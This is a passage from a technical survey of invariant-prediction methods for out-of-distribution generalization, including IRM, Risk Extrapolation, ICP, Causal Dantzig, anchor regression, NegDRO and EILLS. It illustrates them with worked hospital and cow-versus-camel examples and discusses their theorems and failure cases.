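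### Linear classification: several background cues can imitate a cause

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a classification problem in which the label y is 1 or −1. Some features have the same relationship to the label everywhere. Others, the environmental features, have a relationship that varies:

invariant features = yμ_c + Gaussian noise of variance σ_c²

environmental features = yμₑ + Gaussian noise of variance σₑ²

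Only μₑ and σₑ change between environments. The analyst sees some one-to-one function of all these features and has unlimited data.

If that function is linear, there are no more environments than environmental features, and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, then some representation that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition. It also has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing IRM's objective does not select that predictor.

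Suppose two background cues, grass and fences, help to tell cows from camels, and each has variance 1. In one country the grass cue averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, while the fence cue averages 1 and −1. In another country the two cues swap averages. Their sum still averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. A third country where both cues average 1 for cows and −1 for camels would reveal that the sum can change too. With a hundred cues there are many more combinations to rule out, and photographs probably have far more background cues than there are collections to train on.

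Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor, provided those features are informative enough.

They also prove that if the environments outnumber the environmental features, then under "mild non-degeneracy conditions" every representation with a nonzero shared optimal classifier uses only invariant features. This result should not be treated as a general rule, because non-causal solutions remain in the hospital example, a regression problem with two environments and only one non-causal variable.

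A similar solution can appear in the classification model. Let the invariant feature z_c have mean ±2, with the sign given by the label, and variance 1. Let the single environmental feature zₑ have mean ±3 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean ±4 and variance 3 in the second. Then 5z_c + zₑ has mean ±13 and variance 26 in the first environment, and mean ±14 and variance 28 in the second. The best logistic weight is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 1 in both environments. If the labels are equally common, this predictor is wrong in about 0.5% of cases in the first environment and 0.4% in the second, compared with 2.3% for z_c alone. The non-degeneracy conditions would have to exclude this case. It is not a rare coincidence, because a similar solution survives small changes to the numbers. A third environment would normally remove it.

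### Nonlinear representations can memorize the environments

In the nonlinear case, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would still remove one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong and construct a predictor to show why.

The construction draws a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and behaves like ERM outside them. In high dimensions almost all the training data fall inside the balls, so the predictor has almost the same training risk as the invariant one and a tiny IRMv1 penalty. With 1,000 environmental features and one reasonable choice of radius, the share of training data outside the balls is provably below one in ten trillion, so no realistic training sample would distinguish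 this predictor from the invariant one.

In a new environment whose typical features are far from all of these balls, the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM almost everywhere. If the link between the environmental features and the label is also sufficiently reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This error rate assumes that the pooled classifier works reasonably well in each training environment, which is when someone would turn to IRM.

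Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally" does not improve on ERM in this setting. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which shows that a bad predictor with a nearly optimal objective exists but not that training a network will find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Still, a low penalty does not guarantee that a flexible network is invariant outside its training data.

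### What the scalar check lets through

Kamath and colleagues compare IRM's ideal objective, where w can be any function, with the scalar version that IRMv1 approximates. In their example, the label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are noisy copies of Y. X1 has the wrong sign with probability 0.1 in every environment. X2 has the wrong sign with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

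All three methods in the table predict the sign of X1, but they differ in the size of the prediction. The loss is half the squared error, and the data is unlimited.

| Method | Size when X1 and X2 agree | Size when they disagree | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
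| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM relies on X2 even more than ERM does, and has a higher loss when β rises to 0.9. When it predicts 0.29, the true mean of Y is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so its predictions are too low in both. When it predicts 0.96, they are slightly too high in both. The scalar check misses these errors because it tests only whether rescaling all predictions together would reduce the loss, and the errors offset each other. Ideal IRM compares the means separately at each prediction and rejects this predictor.

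Adding environments does not help as long as β stays below 0.28 in all of them, because scalar IRM still chooses the same predictor. The opposite is true in the hospital example, where a suitable third hospital would remove the non-causal solution with Gaussian noise but a more flexible w would not, because that solution satisfies even the ideal condition. An analyst who sees IRMv1 fail therefore cannot assume that more environments will help.

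The failure in the table affects confidence but not accuracy, because all three predictors classify every case the same way. It also occurs only when X1 has the wrong sign less than about 15% of the time or more than about 85%. Scalar IRM finds the invariant predictor when X1 is wrong 25% of the time and X2 is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, as in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

The obvious fix is a more flexible w, but Kamath and colleagues left open how to build a practical version. Huh and Baidya's method, MRI, requires the mean prediction given the label, rather than the mean label given the prediction, to be the same in every environment. They prove that a practical version of MRI guarantees invariant predictors in linear problems with enough environments.

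MRI's condition suits problems where the label produces the features, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, but it can go wrong when the features cause the label. In the hospital example, patients with illness y received a mean dose of 0.8y in the first hospital and 0.5y in the second, so the dose, X1, fails the condition. The test reading, X2, averages y in both hospitals, so it passes. Arjovsky and colleagues had raised a similar objection to methods that match the distribution of features given the label, because those methods fail if the distribution of the causal features changes.

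### Choosing among invariant predictors, and learning them from samples

Ideal IRM can also select an invariant predictor that does worse than another outside the training environments. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs, each of which gives an invariant predictor on its own, although no invariant predictor uses both. The first predictor's loss is always 0.47. The second's is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss can approach 0.50 in other environments. The increase in loss is small, but requiring full invariance would not prevent it, because the whole distribution of Y given either input is also the same in every environment. ICP would return the empty set, because it would accept each input separately and the intersection of the accepted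 sets is empty.

They are more positive about whether ideal IRM can recognize invariance at all. Suppose the inputs and the target can take only finitely many values, and the probabilities depend analytically on some parameter of the environment, meaning that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in every environment. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so two environments can rule out all the wrong groupings. This is consistent with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose features are continuous. For scalar IRM, the same theorem requires infinitely many environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameter, even infinitely many environments may not be enough for ideal IRM.

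Sampling error causes another problem. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate small violations of invariance, because its solution varies smoothly with the covariances. Kamath and colleagues tested this with three environments in which X1 has the wrong sign 25% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes to X2. Scalar IRM then returned the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 gave almost the same results as before for small λ, but abruptly switched to the zero predictor as λ grew.

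So λ has to be large enough to enforce the condition but not so large that the predictor fits sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising λ gradually as the sample grows, though they know of no principled way to choose it. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, IRMv1's penalty can be close to zero even when its predictions are not invariant.

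### When the label leaves nothing for the background to add

In the hospital example, the test reading carries information about the illness that the dose does not. In many image collections, however, the invariant features already carry all the available information about the label. If people label photographs by looking at the animal, for example, the background adds nothing once the animal's shape is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features "fully informative" and show that IRM can still fail in classification when the invariant features are of this kind.

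Suppose shape is 1 for cows and 0 for camels, and greenness is also 0 or 1 and usually matches shape. A classifier that answers "cow" when 2 × shape + greenness is at least 1.5 makes no errors in any training environment. It is therefore optimal in all of them and satisfies IRM's condition when the loss is the error rate, however many training environments there are. But it would classify every camel as a cow in a country where greenness is always 2.

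Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed on linear problems of this kind if the training data cover every combination of invariant and spurious features that can occur later. Both fail if the spurious features can move outside their training range. If the invariant features can also move outside their training range, and a gap separates the two classes in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit in the gap equally well but classify points beyond the training data differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because any segment of a straight line determines the whole line.

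Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this point. They wrote that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when a model predicts human annotations, because the relationship between image and label is often stable. Ahuja and colleagues show that even when this relationship is stable, ERM can fail if the background changes too much.

Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours the representation with the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. If greenness matches shape 90% of the time and both classes are equally common, shape and greenness together carry about 1.47 bits. Shape alone carries 1 bit and still predicts perfectly, so the bottleneck discards greenness.

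The bottleneck cannot replace invariance, because a compact effect of the label may predict it better than several causes do. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two by adding the variance of the output to IRMv1's objective. They use variance in place of entropy because variance sets an upper limit on entropy. In theory, the ideal version of this method works whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative about the label. With fully informative features, it requires the invariant features to stay within their training range. In linear regression, it requires more than 2d environments in general position.

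The practical version is less dependable. On one test with fully informative features and three environments, IRM's error rate was 45% and the combined method's was 0%. With six environments, the combined method's error rate was 43%, while the bottleneck without IRM's penalty had 2%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when an analyst does not know which case applies, but given these results, the bottleneck alone seems worth trying as well.

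### Recent work on the supply of environments

More recent work still examines the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors, and treats the central question as whether the chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to a small number of environments. It proposes extrapolating the penalty across data distributions, as if there were more varied environments, and reports improvements on small simulations and on overparameterized models. But for a fixed predictor, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is an average over the data, so if it is zero in both hospitals, it is also zero in any weighted combination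 of them, even with negative weights. Environments made by combining the hospitals this way could not rule out 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2.

Another approach is to learn the environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a 2022 method that uses auxiliary information about each data point to learn how to divide the data into environments, along with the invariant features. This helps when nobody recorded where the data came from, but the auxiliary information has to be checked as carefully as a split chosen by hand. For example, dividing one hospital's patients by their test readings made the test reading look invariant.

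*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats IRM as an approximate substitute for full invariance of the target's distribution given the representation. It uses a separate algorithm to estimate the worst-case risk of IRM's predictor rather than assuming that the substitute works.

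## Weakening to equal risks: Risk Extrapolation

IRM's penalty measures how each environment's risk would change if we rescaled the predictions. Risk Extrapolation (REx) uses only the risks themselves and trains the model to make them both low and equal across environments.

### Training for environments outside the mixtures

REx comes from robust optimization, which minimizes the highest risk over a set of possible environments instead of the average risk. This set often contains all mixtures of the training environments. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights, so it cannot exceed the highest training risk. Training for the worst mixture therefore minimizes the highest training risk, and it prepares the predictor only for new mixtures of the training environments.

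In the hospital example, the dose variance v and the test-noise variance s are 4 and 1 in the first hospital and 1 and 4 in the second. For any linear predictor, a mixture of the two hospitals has the same risk as a single hospital whose v and s are weighted averages of theirs, so mixtures only cover values of s between 1 and 4. The worst mixture for the best predictor is the second hospital alone, which is why robust optimization gave 4/5 X1 + 1/5 X2.

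*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by Krueger and colleagues, allows negative weights as long as all the weights sum to 1. Putting 4/3 on the second hospital and −1/3 on the first gives v = 0 and s = 5, which extrapolates beyond the range of the mixtures, hence the method's name. But weights of 2 and −1 would give v = −2, and a variance can't be negative. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights can produce "distributions" with negative probabilities.

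### MM-REx and V-REx

Minimax REx (MM-REx) minimizes the highest risk over all such combinations in which no weight is below a chosen number λmin. With m environments, the worst combination puts λmin on every environment except the one with the highest risk, so the objective is

(1 − mλmin) maxₑ Rₑ + λmin Σₑ Rₑ

Setting λmin to zero gives ordinary robust optimization. For negative λmin, we can rewrite the objective as

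maxₑ Rₑ + |λmin| Σₑ (highest risk − Rₑ)

The second term is zero if all the risks are equal. If any risks differ, the term grows without limit as λmin goes to minus infinity. In the limit, only predictors with equal risks have a finite objective, and MM-REx picks the one with the lowest risk.

Variance REx (V-REx) penalizes the variance of the risks instead:

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

When β = 0 and the environments have equal weight, this objective is ERM. As β goes to infinity, it also forces the risks to be equal. With two environments, MM-REx penalizes the absolute difference between the risks, and V-REx penalizes the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suggest its smoother gradient may be the reason.

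Both versions can deliberately raise the loss in the easiest environment. In MM-REx, a negative weight on an environment's risk means that raising the risk improves the objective. In V-REx, the effective weight on environment e during training is

1 + (2β/m)(Rₑ − average risk)

An environment's weight is negative when its risk is far enough below the average. For the ERM predictor in the hospital example, the first hospital's weight is about −3.9 at β = 40, so training raises the risk in that hospital.

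The table shows how the hospital example changes as the penalty grows. The last column is for the hospital with the very poor test, where v = 1 and s = 100.

| Objective | Weights on X1 and X2 | Risk in hospital 1 | Risk in hospital 2 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 |
| MM-REx, λmin = 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| V-REx, β = 40 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 3.47 |
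| Either, with an unlimited penalty | 0.67, 0.17 (tied with 1, 0.17) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.50 |

REx raises the first hospital's risk from 0.59 to 0.83 and leaves the second hospital's almost unchanged, but it cuts the risk in the new hospital by more than half. Krueger and colleagues want this kind of trade-off, and they report a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but has the opposite relationship in testing. The penalty that gave the lowest worst-case training risk there was too weak to make the network ignore colour.

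Strengthening the penalty helps only up to β = 40, where the weight on the test reading X2 has fallen to 1/6. For every larger β, that weight stays the same and V-REx equalizes the risks by giving the dose X1 the wrong weight. MM-REx reaches the same point at λmin = −1/3. Below that value, its worst "hospital" has a negative dose variance, so predicting badly from the dose lowers the objective.

The outcome depends on how the training environments differ. These two hospitals differ in both v and s, but v + s = 5 in each, and therefore in every combination of them. No combination matches the hospital with s = 100 and v = 1, where v + s = 101. If the hospitals instead differ only in their laboratories, with v = 1 in both and s equal to 1 and 4, setting λmin to −32 covers a hospital with s = 100 and cuts the weight on the test reading to 1/101. As λmin goes to minus infinity, the weight goes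 to zero.

### When equal risks identify the causes

Although REx aims at prediction and requires less than ICP, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to find the causes.

Theorem 1 covers linear models with squared error. It assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes of Y, that the noise terms are independent and that no environment changes Y's mechanism. If the environments include three do-interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a different value, a predictor with equal risks in all environments must have the causal weights.

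The proof supposes that some weights are wrong. Take the inputs with wrong weights and choose one, Xⱼ, that affects none of the others. Let α be the error in its weight. Fixing Xⱼ at x makes the prediction error αx plus a remainder whose distribution doesn't depend on x. If the remainder has mean k and mean square M, the risk is

α²x² + 2αkx + M

This is a quadratic in x, so it takes any given value for at most two values of x. If three different interventions on Xⱼ all have the same risk, α must therefore be zero, which contradicts the assumption that the weight was wrong.

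The hospital example shows why two interventions are not enough. If we fix the test reading at x, the risk of aX1 + bX2 is (1 − a)²v + 1 + b²x². This risk is the same at x = 1 and x = −1 whatever the weights are. If we add a third intervention at x = 2, the risks are equal only if b = 0. With b = 0, the risk when we fix the dose at x is (1 − a)²x² + 1, and making it equal at three values of x requires a = 1. Equal risks are enough to identify the causes here, without also choosing the lowest risk.

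With ten inputs, the theorem needs 30 environments. ICP's corresponding theorem needs undisturbed data and only one suitable intervention per input, because ICP detects a change in the mean of the residuals even if their average square stays the same. Nguyen and Sabuncu's objection that scientists can rarely intervene on every variable is therefore even more serious for REx.

Theorem 2 covers nonlinear models, but it assumes much more. The environments must include every possible intervention on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, meaning that only the true distribution of Y achieves the lowest expected loss. The lowest achievable loss must also be the same at every input. Under these assumptions, among predictors with equal risk in every environment, the one with the lowest risk is the true distribution of Y given its direct causes.

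To see why, suppose a predictor gives the wrong distribution at some input x. One of the environments fixes the input at x, and there the predictor has a higher risk than the true distribution. Since the true distribution has the same risk in every environment, the wrong predictor cannot match that risk in all of them.

Krueger and colleagues say that this theorem is only meant to provide insight, because it requires uncountably many environments. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer REx to ordinary robust optimization. Under the same assumptions, every wrong predictor has a higher worst-case risk than the true distribution, so minimizing the highest risk would also find the true distribution.

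Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, drop the requirement for particular interventions. They assume that Y is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same argument. A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus the causal predictor's. Among predictors with equal risk across environments, the one with the lowest risk must have the same excess risk in every environment, and this excess cannot be above zero. The argument also assumes that only the causal weights meet both requirements, so this predictor must be the causal one.

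This is more general than Theorem 1, but the last assumption is close to the conclusion itself. The assumption fails for the two original hospitals, where 2/3 X1 + 1/6 X2 has an excess risk of −1/6 in both, but holds after we add a third hospital with v = 1 and s = 1. An analyst can't check it directly, because the calculation requires the covariance between the inputs and the noise in Y, which depends on the unknown causal weights.

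### When the noise in Y changes

All these results require the causal predictor to have the same risk in every environment. This condition fails in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, where the variance σ² of X1 and of the noise in Y changes between environments, while the noise in X2 keeps a variance of 1. As calculated earlier, REx selects the effect X2, while IRM selects the cause X1. Adding environments with other values of σ² doesn't help REx, because using X2 as the prediction of Y gives a risk of 1 in all of them.

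With σ² equal to 10 and 20, ERM predicts 1/16 X1 + 15/16 X2. Its risks are 0.92 and 0.96, which are so close that they give little sign of the problem. V-REx removes this small difference by moving the remaining weight from the cause, X1, to the effect, X2. If a new environment raised the variance of the noise in X2 to 100, V-REx's predictor would have a risk of 100, compared with about 88 for ERM's and σ² for X1 alone.

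An obvious repair is to subtract a baseline from each risk to account for how difficult the environment is. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of Y as the baseline and found that it did not work. The example shows why, since the variance of Y there is 2σ² and the lowest-risk predictors with equal adjusted risks are the zero predictor and 2X1, not the causal predictor X1. Subtracting σ², the variance of the noise in Y, would select X1 alone, but an analyst would have to know the causal predictor to calculate it.

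Krueger and colleagues do not consider it overly restrictive to assume that there are no interventions on Y. The assumption is reasonable if the environments are experiments on known inputs, but it is strong if they are ten hospitals whose doctors may differ in how carefully they grade an illness. Eastwood and colleagues point out that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs this assumption, whereas methods such as IRM do not.

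### Covariate shift: where REx reacts and IRM does not

Under covariate shift, the full set of inputs already satisfies IRM's condition when w can be any function, so IRM gives no reason to choose a different predictor from ERM's. REx is still affected, because a change in the mix of easy and hard inputs changes the risks.

This can help a model that lacks the capacity to do well on every input. In a version of an example from the REx paper, a triage rule has to label patients as mild or severe without any information about them. Labeling a mild case severe gives a loss of 1, and labeling a severe case mild gives a loss of 4. In the two training hospitals, 5% and 15% of cases are severe. ERM and ordinary robust optimization both label everyone mild, for an average loss of 0.2 in the first hospital and 0.6 in the second. In a hospital where 90% of cases are severe, the average loss would be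 3.6.

To equalize the risks, REx labels a random 20% of patients mild and the rest severe. The risk is then 0.8 whatever the proportion of severe cases, which is the lowest that can be guaranteed across all hospitals. However, this doubles the average risk in hospitals like those in the training data.

Limited data can have a similar effect. A model fits inputs poorly if it was trained on few of them, so its risk is higher in environments where those inputs are common. REx then gives those environments more weight. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST that combined covariate shift with a changing link between colour and label.

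Giving hard environments more weight is useful only if the model can improve there. In the earlier example where Y = X1² + noise, a straight line cannot fit the curve. The dose variance is 4 in one environment and 1 in the other, and ERM predicts a constant 2.5, with risks of 35.25 and 5.25. REx predicts a constant 7.5, which equalizes the risks at 45.25 by making the predictor worse in both environments. This constant does better than ERM's only in environments where the dose variance is above 5. If the model could use X1² as an input, its risk would be 1 in both environments, leaving no difference for REx to reduce.

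Inherently noisier inputs cause a problem that is harder to fix, because more capacity or data cannot remove the noise. In the earlier binary example, Y was unpredictable at x = 0 but fairly predictable at x = 1, so equalizing the risks required predictions at x = 1 to be as bad as those at x = 0. REx treats a high loss the same way whether or not better training could reduce it.

Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, designed a regression test with covariate shift. Each input describes a block of material with a stiff region shaped like a digit, and the target is the change in energy when a simulation stretches the block. The region is up to 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background in the training environments and up to 75 or 50 times as stiff in the test environments, a change that has little effect on the energy. They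 also tested two other kinds of shift. IRM, REx and a third method did better than ERM in most cases, but Yuan and colleagues concluded that the field still needs more robust methods.

### Equal training risks are not always evidence of invariance

REx, like IRM, can fail when there are too few environments. In the example with cows and camels, the grass and fence cues swapped averages between two countries, so their sum was equally informative in both. A classifier that uses the animal's shape and this sum has equal risks in the two countries and a lower risk than one that uses shape alone, so its V-REx objective is lower at every β. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens in their linear model whenever there are no more environments than environmental features, the vectors of feature averages are linearly independent, and the features' variance is the same in every environment.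 If we measure risk by the error rate, a similar failure can occur even when the variances differ.

Their nonlinear construction also applies to V-REx. It gives a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on almost all the training data and like ERM elsewhere. If p is the largest share of any training environment's data on which it doesn't behave like the invariant predictor, the variance of its error rates across environments is at most p²/4, compared with zero for the invariant predictor. Because p is small, V-REx's penalty would be nearly the same for both.

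A large network can also make the risks equal by memorizing the training data, which brings them all close to zero. Krueger and colleagues saw this on Colored MNIST, where long enough training with plain ERM reduced both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties almost to zero while the network still relied on colour. If the penalty is strong at the start of training, the network can instead make the risks similar by predicting a constant, before it has learned anything useful.

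They therefore suggest training with ERM first and increasing the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen, which indicates that memorization has begun. This rule needs no data from the test environment, but they developed it from training runs on Colored MNIST and say it needs testing on another task.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The values of β and λmin have no obvious practical meaning. Eastwood and colleagues offer an alternative that treats the training environments as random draws from a population of environments. An analyst chooses a proportion, such as 90%, and training minimizes the level that the predictor's risk should stay below in that proportion of environments. At 50%, this level is the median risk. As the proportion approaches 100%, the solution approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal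 across environments, under some conditions on how the method estimates the distribution of risks.

They tested this on a linear model like the hospital example, where only the noise in X2 varied. With 1,000 environments, the weight on X1 approached 1 and the weight on X2 approached 0 as the chosen proportion rose. With only a few environments, that proportion is at best a rough guide, and it means little if the new environment comes from a different population.

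Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study how quickly different penalties remove a shortcut, a feature that predicts well only under particular training conditions. They use Landau theory, a method from the physics of phase transitions, to approximate the training objective near the point where the model gives the shortcut no weight. Some penalties change the lowest-order term in this approximation and can hold the weight at exactly zero once they are strong enough. V-REx mainly changes the next term, so it shrinks the weight gradually and leaves some of it at every finite β.

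This can be slow, as it is for the hospitals that differ only in their laboratories. The difference between their risks is 3b², so V-REx's penalty is proportional to b⁴ and almost disappears when b is small. The weight on the test reading is 0.29 at β = 0, 0.07 at β = 1,000 and 0.008 at β = 1,000,000. Once β is large, it has to increase about eightfold to halve the weight.

Wang and colleagues observed the same gradual shrinkage in small networks trained on constructed data. Increasing the penalty weight β can also damage the features the model should keep. In their experiments, this damage began earlier with 256 observations per environment than with 8,192, which is consistent with sampling error being larger in small environments. An analyst with little data may therefore have to stop increasing β while the predictor still uses some of the shortcut.

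## Faster and milder methods that still aim at the causes

IRM and REx work in some settings where ICP returns nothing, but they usually lack its guarantee about causes. Other methods still have a theorem about the causes. Some of these allow hidden variables or changes in Y's noise, and others avoid testing all 2^p subsets of p variables, but most assume more than ICP does about how the environments differ.

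### ICP's own weaker hypotheses

Peters and colleagues' weaker condition for hidden common causes requires only that Y minus some weighted sum of a set's variables have the same distribution in every environment. Suppose a hidden genetic trait H of variance 1 raises both the toxin dose X1 and the illness Y:

X1 = H + noise of variance u

Y = X1 + H + noise of variance 1

If u changes from 1 to 4, the least-squares slope of Y on X1 falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so ICP's usual test rejects {X1} given enough data. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y rises from 6 to 9. But Y − X1 is H plus noise in both environments, so {X1} passes the weaker test and ICP returns it.

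The argument for the 1 − α guarantee still applies, as long as the hidden variable has the same distribution and the same effect on Y in every environment. But least squares no longer gives the right weights, so the test has to search for them, and there are still 2^p sets to test. More wrong sets also pass the test. In the factory example with a hidden trait, where ICP wrongly returned years of service, this version returns nothing because {X0} and {X1} both pass and have no variable in common.

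Their other hypothesis, which tolerates up to V environments that changed Y's mechanism, has a similar drawback. With unlimited data, a variable stays in the output only if ICP would also return it from every collection left after dropping up to V environments in which at least one set passes. With three hospitals and V = 1, the output is empty if two hospitals are identical, because every set, including the empty set, passes on that pair.

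### Causal Dantzig and anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed Causal Dantzig in 2019. It avoids the search over subsets by assuming more about the interventions. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) explain in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* that it requires the average product of each input with the residual Y − Xβ to be the same in every environment. This average need not be zero, as it must be for a least-squares solution.

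Let G be the matrix of average products between inputs, and c the vector of average products between the inputs and Y. With two environments the condition becomes

(G₁ − G₂)β = c₁ − c₂

In the hospital example, where the dose variance v and test-noise variance s are 4 and 1 in the first hospital and 1 and 4 in the second, a predictor aX1 + bX2 has to satisfy

3a + 3b = 3

3a = 3

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so two hospitals are enough to recover the causal weights by solving one small system of linear equations. In general, two environments are enough if G₁ − G₂ is invertible. If the environments barely differ, G₁ − G₂ is close to singular and small sampling errors cause large errors in β.

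The method works because the residual at the causal weights is Y's noise, whose average product is 0 with X1 and 1 with the test reading X2 in both hospitals. To keep these averages the same across environments in general, Causal Dantzig assumes that the whole system is linear with fixed coefficients and that environments only add independent shifts or noise to the inputs. It allows hidden common causes because their contribution to the averages also stays fixed. In the hidden-trait example, the method gives X1 a weight of 1.

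ICP makes no such assumption about the other variables. Suppose the second hospital's test also responds half as strongly to Y, so that X2 = Y/2 + noise. ICP still returns {X1}, but Causal Dantzig returns 1.23 X1 − 0.19 X2, because the average product of X2 with Y's noise is 1 at the first hospital and 1/2 at the second.

Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, also assumes a linear system with additive shifts, but aims at a different guarantee. It bounds how strong future shifts can be instead of trying to identify the causes. When the environments serve as the "anchors", it minimizes

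average residual variance within environments + γ × variance of the environments' mean residuals

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Larger values protect against shifts of the same kind as those in the training data but up to √γ times as large. Suppose two laboratories add offsets of −1 and 1 to the test readings, and v and s are both 1. The weight on X2 is then 1/(2 + γ), with the remaining weight on X1. At γ = 9, the weight on X2 is 1/11, which gives the lowest worst-case risk if offsets can reach 3 in either direction.

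Anchor regression needs only two environments and one regression, but it protects only against shifts in directions where the environments' means differ. In the original hospital example every mean is zero, so it gives the same answer as ERM. Even a very large γ does not always identify causes. For example, if a hidden trait affected both dose and illness and only the laboratories' offsets varied, the weight on the dose would remain biased.

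### NegDRO: when equal risks identify the causes

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) proposes negative-weight distributionally robust optimization (NegDRO). It minimizes the highest weighted combination of the environments' risks and allows some weights to be negative, as MM-REx does. According to Zhang and colleagues, NegDRO identifies the causal coefficients by making the risks equal. In the hospital example, however, requiring equal risks selected a predictor that used the test reading. The results differ because NegDRO assumes, as Causal Dantzig does, a linear system with fixed coefficients and additive interventions that do not change Y's equation.

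To see how these help, let β* be the causal weights, ε the noise in Y and Δ = β* − β the error in a predictor's weights. The predictor's risk in environment e is

E[ε²] + 2ΔᵀE[Xε] + ΔᵀGₑΔ

The first term is the same in every environment because no environment changes Y's noise. The second is the same because additive interventions do not change how the inputs relate to that noise. The risks in environments e and f therefore differ by Δᵀ(Gₑ − G_f)Δ. If every weighted sum of the inputs has a larger average square in e than in f, this difference is zero only when Δ = 0, so only the causal weights have the same risk in both environments.

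The two original hospitals do not meet this condition. Their risks differ by 3(1 − a − b)² − 3b², and the two terms can cancel. If v and s were both 1 in one hospital and both 4 in the other, the difference would be 3(1 − a − b)² + 3b², which is zero only for the predictor that uses X1 alone. The third hospital, with v = s = 1, solved the problem earlier for the same reason, since each original hospital has more variance than it in one noise term and no less in the other.

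Two environments can therefore be enough, while the REx theorem required three interventions on each input. That theorem used do-interventions, which cut a variable off from Y's noise and so change the second term of the risk. Additive interventions leave that term fixed, which is also why hidden common causes are not a problem.

Under these assumptions, though, Causal Dantzig needs less variation between hospitals. It recovered X1 from the original two hospitals, where requiring equal risks did not. NegDRO also approaches the causal coefficients only as it allows hospitals increasingly negative weights, without limit. In the pair of hospitals where both variances differ, its coefficient on X2 is 1/5 with no negative weights and 1/35 when weights can go down to −10.

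Negative weights also make the objective nonconvex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum instead of the global one. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* presents an efficient algorithm for finding the global minimum as its main contribution. The global minimum is useful only if the assumptions hold. For example, if the noisier of those two hospitals keeps the usual test and the other's test responds half as strongly, 0.91 X1 + 0.20 X2 has a risk of about 0.85 in both hospitals, lower than the true cause's risk of 1.

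### Environment-invariant least squares

Environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS; Fan, Fang, Gu and Zhang, 2024) assumes that Y depends linearly on its direct causes, with the same coefficients in every environment, and that the noise is uncorrelated with those causes in each environment. The noise distribution may differ between environments, and the method does not restrict how environments change the inputs.

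EILLS adds a penalty to the pooled risk. In each environment, the penalty squares the average product of the residual with each variable the predictor uses. These averages are all zero only if the predictor's weights are the least-squares weights on its chosen set in every environment. IRMv1's check is weaker because it tests only the prediction as a whole, so errors on different variables can cancel. In the hospital example, EILLS accepts only X1 alone or the empty set, and chooses X1 because it predicts better.

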